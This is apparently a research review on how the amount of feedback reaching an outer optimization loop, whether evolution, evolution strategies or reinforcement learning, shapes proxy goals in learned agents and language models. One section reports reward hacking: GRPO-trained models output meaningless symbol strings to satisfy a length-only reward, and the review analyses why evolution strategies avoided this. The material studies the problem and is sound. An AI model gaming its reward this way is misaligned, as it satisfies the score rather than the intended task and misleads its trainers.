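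Oddly, in the single step after a meal, the best function gave the agent a larger reward if it was thirsty (1.0) than if it was not (0.5). The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, so it got the larger reward only if thirst happened to return at that moment. It could not choose between the two states, so the difference did no harm. In a world where thirst slowed eating without preventing it, the same agent might go without water to earn the larger reward. More feedback from the original world would not correct this, because the difference had no effect there.

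The second experiment put the food in two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reports the best of 54,000 reward functions for two versions of this world, with fitness averaged over 200 random environments. In the first version, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. The best function gave a hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open, although opening a box did not itself add to fitness.

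In the second version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward function now gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so it still favoured opening boxes, but less strongly. Agents with this reward spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn about the boxes at that point. The two versions differed in both lifetime and the timing of food, so the change in the best reward can't be attributed to lifetime alone.

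In the third experiment, a worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent could see it only when it was on the same square. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent planned its moves using a learned model of the world, but it did not remember which corridors it had recently checked. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 61, and one with the best reward function ate 409. Singh and colleagues had selected only for eating worms, but the best reward function rewarded novelty more than food. It gave 0.147 for eating and about 0.89, six times as much, for taking an action that the agent had not taken from the same spot for ten steps.

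### Why narrow feedback is not necessary for proxies

In these experiments, the outer loop had nearly all the information it could use. Identifying one of 54,000 reward functions takes at most log2(54,000), or 15.7 bits, and the outer loop tested every function. At 200 lives per function, each version of the box world required 10.8 million lives, before counting repeats with different learning rates. Averaging over 200 lives also reduces the random error to about a fourteenth of the error from a single life. The functions tested included fitness-based ones, but others performed better.

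Proxy goals can therefore arise without narrow feedback, so finding one in humans or simulated agents is not by itself evidence that the feedback was narrow. Bandwidth could still have an additional effect, since a noisier search might have produced worse proxies or added features that served no purpose.

Some rewards are only temporary aids to learning. A shaping reward, for example, gives an agent hints about its progress but leaves the best long-run behaviour unchanged. It is equivalent to starting the agent with better initial estimates, and its influence fades as the agent learns. The rewards that Singh and colleagues found act as goals, because they change which behaviour is best by the agent's own standard. The worm-hunting agent kept exploring all its life, and the agents with empty boxes would have stopped opening them if the reward for doing so had faded too early.

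### Removing the learner's limits

Singh and colleagues suggest that rewards like these compensate for an agent's short life and other limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. They reused the three corridors but let the agent always see the worm. Finding the shortest route sometimes required planning eight steps ahead. For every planning depth from zero to nine, they searched for the best combination of rewards for eating and novelty, then tested it over 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

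An agent that could not plan moved at random, so its reward made no difference. At intermediate planning depths, the novelty reward helped greatly, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning would have. From eight steps upward, an agent rewarded only for eating behaved perfectly, so no other reward could improve on it. The search for rewards was equally thorough at every depth, so the proxy's advantage depended on the learner's limits.

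In the toy model's terms, planning eight steps ahead removes k, the penalty for pursuing the true goal directly. The true goal still might not evolve, because an agent with a slight taste for novelty that never changes its route would have exactly the same fitness as one rewarded only for eating. The learner's limits may explain why a proxy evolves, and rare conflicts between the proxy and the true goal, or weak selection, may explain why it remains after those limits are gone.

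Memory had a similar effect. When the worm was hidden, an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 0.115 worms per step when rewarded only for eating. An agent without this memory ate almost none with that reward and 0.075 per step with the best mixture of rewards for eating and novelty, so rewarding novelty made up for about two thirds of the loss. Sorg and colleagues also tried a standard control task, in which a program swings a jointed arm above a line. Rewarding the arm's height improved learning at every setting except the one where the program had the least precise information about the arm's position.

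Another way to remove the need for a proxy is to give the learner the outer objective as its reward. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) did this with a reward designed to match the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes, including copies carried by its relatives. In two simple worlds, the agents became better at surviving and reproducing than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. The agents learned from the whole record of their actions and what followed, which such algorithms discard, so they had more feedback as well as a different goal. The comparison also doesn't show whether the best available proxy would have done better.

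Abrantes and colleagues point out another source of divergence. When many agents evolve together, the best reward for one of them depends on how the others behave, so the reward that selection favors changes as the others evolve. The agents of Batali and Grundy and those of Singh and Sorg lived alone, so they did not have this problem.

### Selection and meta-gradients as outer loops

An outer loop that computes meta-gradients gets much denser feedback than selection does. Let η be the numbers that define an agent's reward and θ′ the weights it ends up with after learning from that reward. The effect of the reward on fitness is then

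$$\frac{dF}{d\eta}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}.$$

The first factor is how much a change in what the agent learns alters its fitness, and the second is how much a small change in the reward alters what the agent learns. For example, if raising the reward for drinking by 0.01 leads an agent to drink two more times, and each drink allows three more meals, the agent eats six more meals. The program computes this product for every number in η at once.

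In 2010, researchers applied a method of this type to the thirst and box worlds and, starting from random rewards, found reward functions that performed well. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* describes a selection method that Singh's colleagues and others could apply to the same kind of problem. It says searching for rewards is likely to help when environments vary or change, or when lives are short. Exhaustive search, selection and gradients are all ways to look for the reward that produces the most fitness. If that reward includes a dislike of thirst, an outer loop with more information should find the dislike sooner rather than remove it.

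*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018) compares selection with meta-gradients. The gradient method, MAML, searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. The evolutionary method selected starting weights and learning settings by how well networks performed after learning. It was competitive with MAML on the same tasks and did not need access to gradients. This fits the hypothesis that bandwidth has little effect on the result of training, but only for competence. Both methods kept the task's own objective, so neither could produce a proxy reward.

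Zheng and colleagues (2020) did learn rewards in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* Their outer loop used meta-gradients to adjust a reward function over many lifetimes, and the resulting rewards encouraged agents to explore before settling on what worked. The rewards still helped when the researchers gave them to different kinds of learner or changed what actions did. So dense feedback also produced rewards that differed from the outer objective, as we would expect from the exhaustive searches. The researchers measured how well agents performed in the new conditions, but did not test cases designed to make the learned reward conflict with the objective.

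More recent work has extended the outer loop to the learning rule. Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, used meta-gradients and the experience of many agents to discover a rule that outperformed human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari video games. The rule also did well on tasks not used to discover it. The reward came from the tasks, so these results show that the rule generalizes but are not evidence about evolved goals.

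*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) comes closer to the question. It combines agents that learn from rewards with a simplified evolutionary process, and lets the rewards keep changing. The agents abandoned a behaviour that their rewards initially favoured but that harmed them. This shows that a bad goal can be corrected if the evolutionary process continues. A test of divergence would instead hold the rewards fixed while the situation changed.

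Computing a meta-gradient through a long life takes a lot of memory, so programs often compute it over only a limited number of learning steps. The shortened gradient can miss effects that appear later, such as the benefit of playing with empty boxes for 10,000 steps. Selection provides less information per life but can score the entire life. If the two methods produced different goals, the cause might therefore be how much of each life they covered rather than their bandwidth. An experimenter could rule this out by using lives short enough to differentiate in full.

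### A limit on storage

Shuvaev and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, studied how much a genome can store. A small network representing the genome generated the weights of a much larger one, so the large network could start only with connections that the small one could encode. This compressed several standard networks by a few orders of magnitude. Before any learning, the large networks sometimes performed almost as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, the compression also helped them learn new tasks.

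Shuvaev and colleagues trained the small network with gradients, so it had dense feedback but little storage. The method lets an experimenter vary storage without changing the feedback, so it would be a natural way to test whether a small genome favours proxies because they are simpler to encode. Their experiments did not test this, because the tasks supplied the objective and the genome encoded only abilities.

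### Behaviour outside training

An evolved strategy can stop working when the world changes, but it may be hard to tell whether the goal or the skill is at fault. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) evolved very simple controllers that steered a body around a simulated dish. Their lives ran down twenty times more slowly near food, and whenever one expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the body. Each condition had 2,048 lineages and three independent runs. In the first world, the controllers evolved to push constantly backward, which happened to keep the body near the food, although steering by the sensors would have worked better.

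In a later world, Shkolnikov reversed the food sensor halfway through the run. Populations that continued to evolve acquired a new response, while frozen controllers steered away from the food. The frozen controllers may have been pursuing a sensor reading all along, or they could equally have lacked the skill to interpret the reversed signal. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the controllers could not learn. An agent with an inner loop would learn to approach food again if its reward came from food, or to keep the old sensor reading high if its reward came from that reading.

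Sorg and colleagues came closest to testing an evolved goal outside the conditions that produced it. They searched for the best reward in each of two worlds, both of which had one place where the agent's model predicted poorly. In one world, this was a dark room where the agent lost track of its position. In the other, it was a fan that blew the agent away from the food. In both worlds, the best reward strongly penalized places where the model made errors, so the agent took a longer but reliable route. The researchers then swapped the rewards between the worlds.

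| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| Best for the dark room | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| Best for the fan | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Best strategy that avoids the difficult place | 0.090 | 0.083 |

The proxies still worked in the world with the fan, where the reward found in the dark room achieved 97% of the best reward's result and more than twice the result of a reward given only for eating. A proxy can evidently remain useful in new surroundings as long as the reason it was useful still holds.

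In both worlds, however, avoiding the unpredictable place was the right choice. Putting the worm inside the dark room would make the agent's dislike of unpredictable places conflict with eating, and the number of worms it then failed to eat would measure its proxy-goal divergence. None of these experiments both created such a conflict and varied how much information about fitness the outer loop received.

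## Experiments that change population size and noise in evolutionary training

Researchers who train networks by evolution often change the number of candidates and the amount of noise in their scores, both of which affect feedback bandwidth. They usually want to save computation, so they measure how well the trained network does its task. Some have also checked whether it exploits flaws in the score or loses abilities it had before training. These researchers did not test for proxy goals, but their results help to predict what else will change when an experimenter reduces feedback bandwidth.

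### More candidates or more tests of each one

Suppose a program can run 1,000 tests per generation. It can test 1,000 candidates once each, or test 100 candidates ten times each to average out some of the luck. *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments* (Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette, 1988) analysed this choice for genetic algorithms, which breed new candidates by mixing and mutating the better old ones. It showed that less accurate scores sometimes make the search more efficient, and supported this with a case study on aligning digital images. According to *Dynamic Control of Genetic Algorithms in a Noisy Environment*, the most common approach is to fix the total budget and look for the best population size.

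A short calculation shows when accuracy is worth paying for. Let the ten candidates with the highest average scores become parents, and let V_q and V_e be the variances of quality and luck. If each candidate takes m tests, the parents' true quality exceeds the population average by about

$$\frac{i}{\sqrt{1+V_e/(mV_q)}}$$

standard deviations of quality. Here i is how far the selected scores lie above the average score, in standard deviations. It is about 2.67 for the top 1% of candidates and 1.76 for the top 10%.

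| Use of 1,000 tests | Gain if luck and quality vary equally | Gain if luck has 100 times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, one test each | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| 100 candidates, ten tests each | 1.7 | 0.53 |

Testing more candidates works better with moderate noise, but retesting doubles the gain when noise is heavy. The limit on the information in the scores is about 7 bits either way, so two populations with the same nominal bandwidth can improve at different speeds.

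An ES should nearly always do better with more candidates than with repeated tests of fewer. The squared cosine between its update and the gradient is roughly proportional to the number of candidates times the share of score variance that comes from quality. This value is 5.5 times as high for 1,000 candidates tested once as for 100 tested ten times each when noise is moderate, and 1.09 times as high when noise is heavy.

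A larger population can also compensate for noise, depending on the selection rule. Rattray and Shapiro (1998) studied Boltzmann selection in *Noisy fitness evaluation in genetic algorithms and the dynamics of learning*. Under this rule, a candidate with score F becomes a parent with probability proportional to e^(βF), so noise that adds ξ to the score multiplies this weight by e^(βξ). In an infinite population, the noise has the same distribution among candidates of every quality, so the average multiplier is the same for all of them and cancels. In a finite population, one very lucky candidate can supply many of the parents, which reduces variation. Rattray and Shapiro showed that, for large problems and weak selection, increasing the population size removes this effect. If the program instead keeps a fixed top percentage of candidates by score, noise reduces the gain from selection at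 any population size.

### When ES behaves like noisy gradient descent

In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured how closely ES follows the gradient when training a network with 3,274,634 weights to recognize handwritten digits. Each update used 10,000 candidates. At every update, they also computed the exact gradient for the same 50 images, without using it for training.

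The correlation between the ES update and the exact gradient averaged 3.9%, while the formula for a linear score with no noise predicts about 5.5%. Exact gradients from two different batches of 50 images had a correlation of 39% with each other. ES would need around 590,000 candidates to reach 39%, according to the formula. Yet after 2,000 updates, the ES network classified 96.99% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent.

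Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to exact gradients until their correlation with the original gradients matched that of ES. At a correlation of 3.9%, the noise is about 26 times as long as the gradient. The noisy gradient method learned at almost exactly the same rate as ES, and its accuracy rose and fell at the same points in training.

The noisy method had access to every weight and used the backward pass, but it performed no better than ES once its corrections were equally inaccurate. On this task, then, the advantage of white-box access came from the accuracy of the corrections. The match depended on small perturbations and concerned accuracy on digits, so the two methods could still produce different behaviour on other inputs. Even so, experimenters can use the noisy method to imitate ES at different population sizes with little compute.

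### How small a population can be

Later work on language models used far fewer candidates. Dailey and colleagues took checkpoints from a model learning small Sudoku puzzles and computed 30 independent ES updates at each of several population sizes. The average improvement per update grew with population size, then levelled off at around 30 candidates. They also trained a digit classifier with 60,000 weights from scratch using 16 candidates, so small populations can work without pretraining.

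Changing the size of the perturbations may also change the bandwidth. Even without randomness in the model's answers, its score jumps up and down as the weights change slightly, which acts like luck. Larger perturbations make the real differences between candidates stand out from these jumps. In the linear model, making perturbations ten times as large multiplies the variance of quality by 100, which increases the bandwidth as much as averaging 100 tests per candidate. But if perturbations are too large, curvature hides the slope. In the Sudoku experiment, perturbations of 0.001 produced much faster learning than perturbations of 0.0001, even though nearly all the candidates were worse than the original model.

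In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the population size for three models learning to solve school mathematics problems. The table shows the models' smoothed training rewards after 300 updates.

| Model size | 8 candidates | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
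| 3 billion | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

With eight candidates, the smallest model's reward fell from 0.478 after 100 updates to 0.442 after 300, while with 64 candidates it rose from 0.509 to 0.529. More training of the same kind would evidently not have closed the gap, but smaller steps might have. In Dailey and colleagues' model, halving the step size halves the gain from moving uphill but cuts the loss from moving sideways to a quarter. The result is therefore compatible with the hypothesis that bandwidth affects only training time, provided the experimenter adjusts the step size.

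Large populations also bring diminishing returns in a related method. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests 100 to 5,000 perturbations on a model with 3 billion weights. The gain in mathematics peaked at 500 perturbations, and the gain on a task involving stories levelled off between 1,000 and 5,000.

### Graded scores and right-or-wrong scores

Earlier researchers had fine-tuned language models with a single pair of candidates, but ES with right-or-wrong rewards often seemed to need about 30. Cho and Han (2026) investigated why in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Each pair in their experiments consists of one model with a random vector added to its weights and another with the same vector subtracted. The difference between their scores determines which way the weights move.

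The single-pair method used a graded score, the log probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Almost any change in the weights changes this score, so the two candidates virtually never tie. With right-or-wrong scores, they tie whenever they answer the same number of questions correctly, and a tie gives no direction. Cho and Han estimate the probability of a tie as

$$q\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}},$$

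where B is the number of questions, p is the model's accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between the two candidates' successes on individual questions. For a model with 1.5 billion weights answering 16 questions, p was 0.466 and ρ was 0.424. The formula gives 0.186, and the measured rate was 0.19. Across 12 combinations of model and batch size, the average error was 0.02.

Small populations failed mainly because of normalization, the usual practice of subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Ties were too rare to explain the failures, since with two pairs, both would tie only about 3.6% of the time in this example. Suppose instead that one pair differs by a single correct answer and the other pair ties. After normalization, their values are +1 and −1, the same as if the first pair had differed by ten answers. The program then takes a full-sized step on very weak evidence,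 and half of that step is based on a tie.

Cho and Han trained three sizes of model on two tasks, using two pairs per update and three random seeds. With normalization, accuracy collapsed in all six combinations of model and task. Without it, accuracy improved in five and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on school mathematics. They conclude that the implementation can create a need for about 30 candidates, but do not claim that two pairs are always enough.

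Ba and colleagues found that normalization helped in their experiments. The two results are compatible if those experiments used enough candidates to estimate the standard deviation well. In a study of bandwidth, changing the population size can therefore also change how well the update rule works, so an experimenter should compare population sizes both with and without normalization.

Cho and Han also prove that, for graded scores, population size can be traded for the number of updates. If the step size grows in proportion to the population and the total number of pairs stays the same, the average movement and its random spread do not change. The proof assumes that the slope stays roughly constant, so it applies to short stretches of training.

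### Thirty candidates against policy gradients

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with policy-gradient methods, mainly GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Policy-gradient methods use gradients to make well-rewarded answers more likely. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training raises or lowers the probability of every token (a word or part of one) in an answer according to whether the whole answer scored above the group's average.

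In the Countdown task, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on 200 problems and tested them on 2,000 others. ES used 30 candidates and the same settings for every model, while the researchers tuned some of the policy-gradient methods separately for each one. All methods used the same total number of scored answers.

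| Model | Before training | Best policy-gradient method | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

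ES scored highest in every comparison, but the quality of the GRPO software also made a large difference. On the smallest Qwen model, one GRPO implementation reached 0.3% and another reached 13.0%.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) partially replicated this comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* and got the opposite result. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO did better than ES in seven of the eight cases. On Countdown with the smallest Llama model, ES scored 15.2%, close to Qiu and colleagues' figure, but GRPO scored 37.6%, compared with 14.9% in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from how well each group ran GRPO. Hoy and colleagues found a small advantage for ES on all four of their tasks when it ran for 300 updates, including 78.6% against 74.5% on Countdown. ES with 30 candidates seems able to compete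 with policy gradients on these tasks, but these results don't show that it is generally better.

### Short answers and nonsense

Qiu and colleagues' other main experiment is closer to AI safety. They trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights to give short answers, using just two prompts. One asked for the sum of 3 and 5. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can and penguins are birds. The reward was

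$$R=-\,|\,\text{length of answer}-\text{length of reference answer}\,|.$$

The reference answers were "8" and "No", but the reward compared only the length of the model's answer with the length of the reference. Any single character would therefore earn the full reward on the first prompt. The researchers tested the models on eight other simple questions, sampling 20 answers to each. They rescaled the rewards so that 1 meant a perfect match in length and 0 meant a difference of 2,000 characters.

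GRPO could include a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model's behaviour. When β was 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. ES had no such penalty and never produced these strings. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 updates, and the table gives averages and standard deviations for settings with average rewards above 0.85. KL is the estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

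| Method | Reward | KL |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 (hacked runs left out) | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 (hacked runs left out) | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

A reward of 0.919 still means an average difference of about 160 characters, so the ES models were still far from the limit of what the reward encouraged. ES had 12 runs without hacking, including those from a third setting with smaller perturbations. If the true hacking rate were 22% per run, 12 runs without hacking would still occur about 5% of the time.

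The experiment measured reward hacking, not proxy-goal divergence, because the reward favoured meaningless symbols of the right length. It also did not vary bandwidth on its own. Both methods used 30 answers per prompt, so the number of scores was similar, but they differed in feedback density, where the randomness entered, and how they turned scores into changes to the model.

### Why ES did not produce nonsense

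Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES avoided hacking because it optimizes a whole neighbourhood of models. ES tries to raise the average score of the perturbed copies,

$$F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big],$$

not just the score of the model at the centre. Suppose a hacking model scores 1, but only one in ten of its perturbed copies also hacks and the rest score 0.8. The neighbourhood's average is then 0.82. A model that gives brief, sensible answers and scores 0.9 even when perturbed would be preferable. This explanation requires hacks to be more fragile than honest solutions, which an experimenter could test by perturbing the weights of a hacked GRPO model and counting how many copies still produced nonsense.

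Dailey and colleagues' results cast some doubt on how strongly ES favours models whose neighbours also score well. After 500 updates on Sudoku, the perturbed copies scored several standard deviations below the central model, so ES could still find a fragile solution.

Another possible explanation is that ES changed the model's behaviour less. KL was lower for ES, but it didn't closely track hacking. GRPO with β = 0.0167 had the highest average KL in the table and did not hack. ES with the larger perturbations had nearly the same KL as the GRPO runs that avoided hacking without a penalty. Hoy and colleagues also found, when they trained models on several tasks in sequence, that ES does not always change behaviour less.

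How the models chose their words may be enough to explain the difference. GRPO samples tokens at random, so it occasionally produces unlikely answers. If the original model wrote nonsense once in 1,000 answers, nonsense would appear about 60 times in 1,000 updates with two prompts and 30 answers each, and GRPO could reinforce it whenever it scored well. ES used greedy decoding during training, so the model always picked the most likely token. A nonsense answer would be scored only if a perturbation made nonsense the model's first choice. Qiu and colleagues also mention that sampling at every token makes hacks easier to find.

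This would make the result an example of Wahi's point that weak selection protects mainly against exploits that are rare to begin with. Running ES with random sampling would test the explanation, as would using a reward with a flaw that the original model already exploits in its most likely answers. If ES learned that hack as readily as GRPO, its good behaviour on the conciseness task would be weak evidence that it is safe on other tasks.

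### Keeping alternative answers

GRPO can also make a model's answers less varied. Ba and colleagues measured how often a model got a question right on one attempt and how often at least one of 32 attempts was right. They trained three models on school mathematics and a fourth on harder problems, using roughly equal computation for ES and GRPO. The averages below cover six tasks for the first three models and four mathematics tests for the fourth.

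| Model | One attempt: original / GRPO / ES | At least one of 32: original / GRPO / ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

GRPO was better on a single attempt and ES was better over 32, though some differences were small. For the largest model, ES slightly lowered the single-attempt average. Ba and colleagues report that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) found a similar advantage for ES over many attempts.

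Over 32 attempts, ES scored higher than both the original model and GRPO for all four models. If ES had preserved variety only because it trained the models less, its results should have fallen between those two. Ba and colleagues argue that a population of differently perturbed models can solve more problems between them than one model with the same average success rate, and that the combined update can keep some of this advantage. These experiments measured correct answers, so they don't show whether a narrower channel also leaves several goals in one model. If it does, a test would have to sample the model's behaviour many times to find them.

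### Forgetting

The random sideways movement of ES could damage abilities that the training score does not measure. Abdi and colleagues trained a model with ES on 200 Countdown problems and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

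Hoy and colleagues found a more mixed pattern when they trained a model on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 percentage points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Averaged over three runs, behaviour on the other tasks changed 53% as much as behaviour on the task being trained when the model was trained with ES, and 23% as much with GRPO, although the figures varied widely between runs.

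Ba and colleagues dispute that large movement necessarily causes forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as the GRPO models but generally kept their performance on other tasks. The researchers could also undo most of the smaller weight changes without much effect on the trained task. They suggest that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its small training set. This is plausible, since HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. However, Hoy and colleagues saw MMLU losses with only 100 updates per task.

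Population size offers a way to investigate the cause. Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues both used 30 candidates. According to Hoy and colleagues' formula, the squared distance that ES drifts through flat directions is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\frac{\alpha^2Td}{N},$$

where T is the number of updates, so using 120 candidates instead of 30 would halve the distance. If forgetting fell as well while accuracy on the trained task stayed the same, random drift would be the likely cause. If it did not, overfitting would be a better explanation. The same comparison would be useful in a study of proxy goals, because behaviour that changes through random drift can look like the pursuit of a different goal when an experimenter tests only one trained model.

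## Sparse and dense feedback in language model training

Language model developers use gradient descent in two stages whose feedback contains very different amounts of information, though writers who contrast evolution with AI training usually treat it as a single process with a wide feedback channel. In pretraining, a model predicts every next token in a huge collection of text and gets a correction for each one. In much of the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes thousands of tokens before a program gives the whole attempt, or episode, a single score. Both stages count as white-box optimization because they use the backward pass to adjust up to billions of weights.

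### Bits per token and bits per episode

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates the difference in information between sparse and dense feedback. The next token is one of 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so it provides up to 16 bits to an untrained model. Once the model has learned how common each token is, this falls to about 11 bits. By the end of pretraining, the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, so each supplies about 3 bits.

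For reinforcement learning, he assumes episodes of at least 10,000 tokens, in line with the reasoning models of 2025, and about a million tokens for the longest software tasks. A pass or fail at the end of an episode supplies at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token over 10,000 tokens and 0.000001 bits per token over a million.

Even one bit is the best case. If the model passes with probability p, the result contains on average

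$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a pass rate of 50%, this is exactly 1 bit. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass is worth log2(100) = 6.64 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts, while each failure is worth 0.0145 bits because the model was almost certain to fail. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. If the training data had simply contained the right answer, a model that gave it a probability of 1% would have gained 6.64 bits, about 80 times as much.

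Reinforcement learning therefore works badly on tasks that the model nearly always fails, and developers rely on pretraining to raise the pass rate first. Hinton and Nowlan's agents had the same problem in the simulation without learning, because almost every genome got the same lowest score.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why the backward pass doesn't add to these bits. In a simple policy-gradient method, the update from one episode is

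$$G=A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau),$$

where τ is everything the model did in the episode and A is how far its score exceeded the average. The gradient term has a separate value for every weight, but it depends only on the model and its answer. Like the scores in ES, A is the only source of information about the objective.

The limit applies to each episode, and an update can combine many episodes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained for 10,400 updates, with 32 questions per update and 16 answers to each question. Its feedback bandwidth was at most 512 bits per update. That is close to the limit of 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues calculated for a population of 10,000. By this measure, a white-box method can have about as little feedback bandwidth as natural selection might.

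These are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. The limits would be higher if the scores gave partial credit. Thinking Machines Lab notes that they might also be higher with an algorithm that also learns to predict its surroundings.

### How much a model needs to store

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a model should need very little space to store what it learns. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a network's original weights and adds a small adjustable part to each weight matrix W:

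$$W'=W+\gamma BA.$$

At rank 1, B is a single column, A is a single row, and γ is a fixed scale. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17 million weights, but its rank-1 adapter has only 8,192.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, that is about 320,000 bits. Training a rank-1 adapter with 3 million adjustable numbers worked as well as training all the weights, when each used its best learning rate. But in supervised training on larger datasets, small adapters kept up at first and then fell behind as they ran out of capacity. The result on the mathematics problems agrees with the accounting, but it was not a demanding test because the adapter had nearly ten times as many numbers as bits to store.

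*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used far smaller adapters. Its method multiplies a few adjustable numbers by fixed random matrices and shares the result among the network's layers. Training 13 numbers raised the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and training 120 raised it to 95%. With adapters of the same sizes, supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84%.

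The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model received scores for about 90,000 answers during training, but everything it learned from them had to fit in those 208 bits, and everything else in the model came from the original network.

The model may have learned something quite superficial. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and only changed its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Before training, the same model scored 88% on GSM8K in their other experiments, which used a different training setup, so some of the gain from 76% may reflect how it presented its answers. The evidence from harder problems is stronger. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights. Llama models needed around ten times as many adjustable numbers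 as Qwen models, and all the tests were in mathematics.

If stored information were the main constraint, denser rewards should require larger adapters. Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, compared one reward per answer, one per reasoning step and one per token in 54 training runs. Rank-1 adapters matched full training with all three. Each run used only 1,600 answers, so one reward per answer supplied at most 1,600 bits, and even one per step would hardly have filled a rank-1 adapter. The experiment shows that denser rewards do not always require larger adapters, but it did not test adapters near their capacity.

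### A few bits about the right thing

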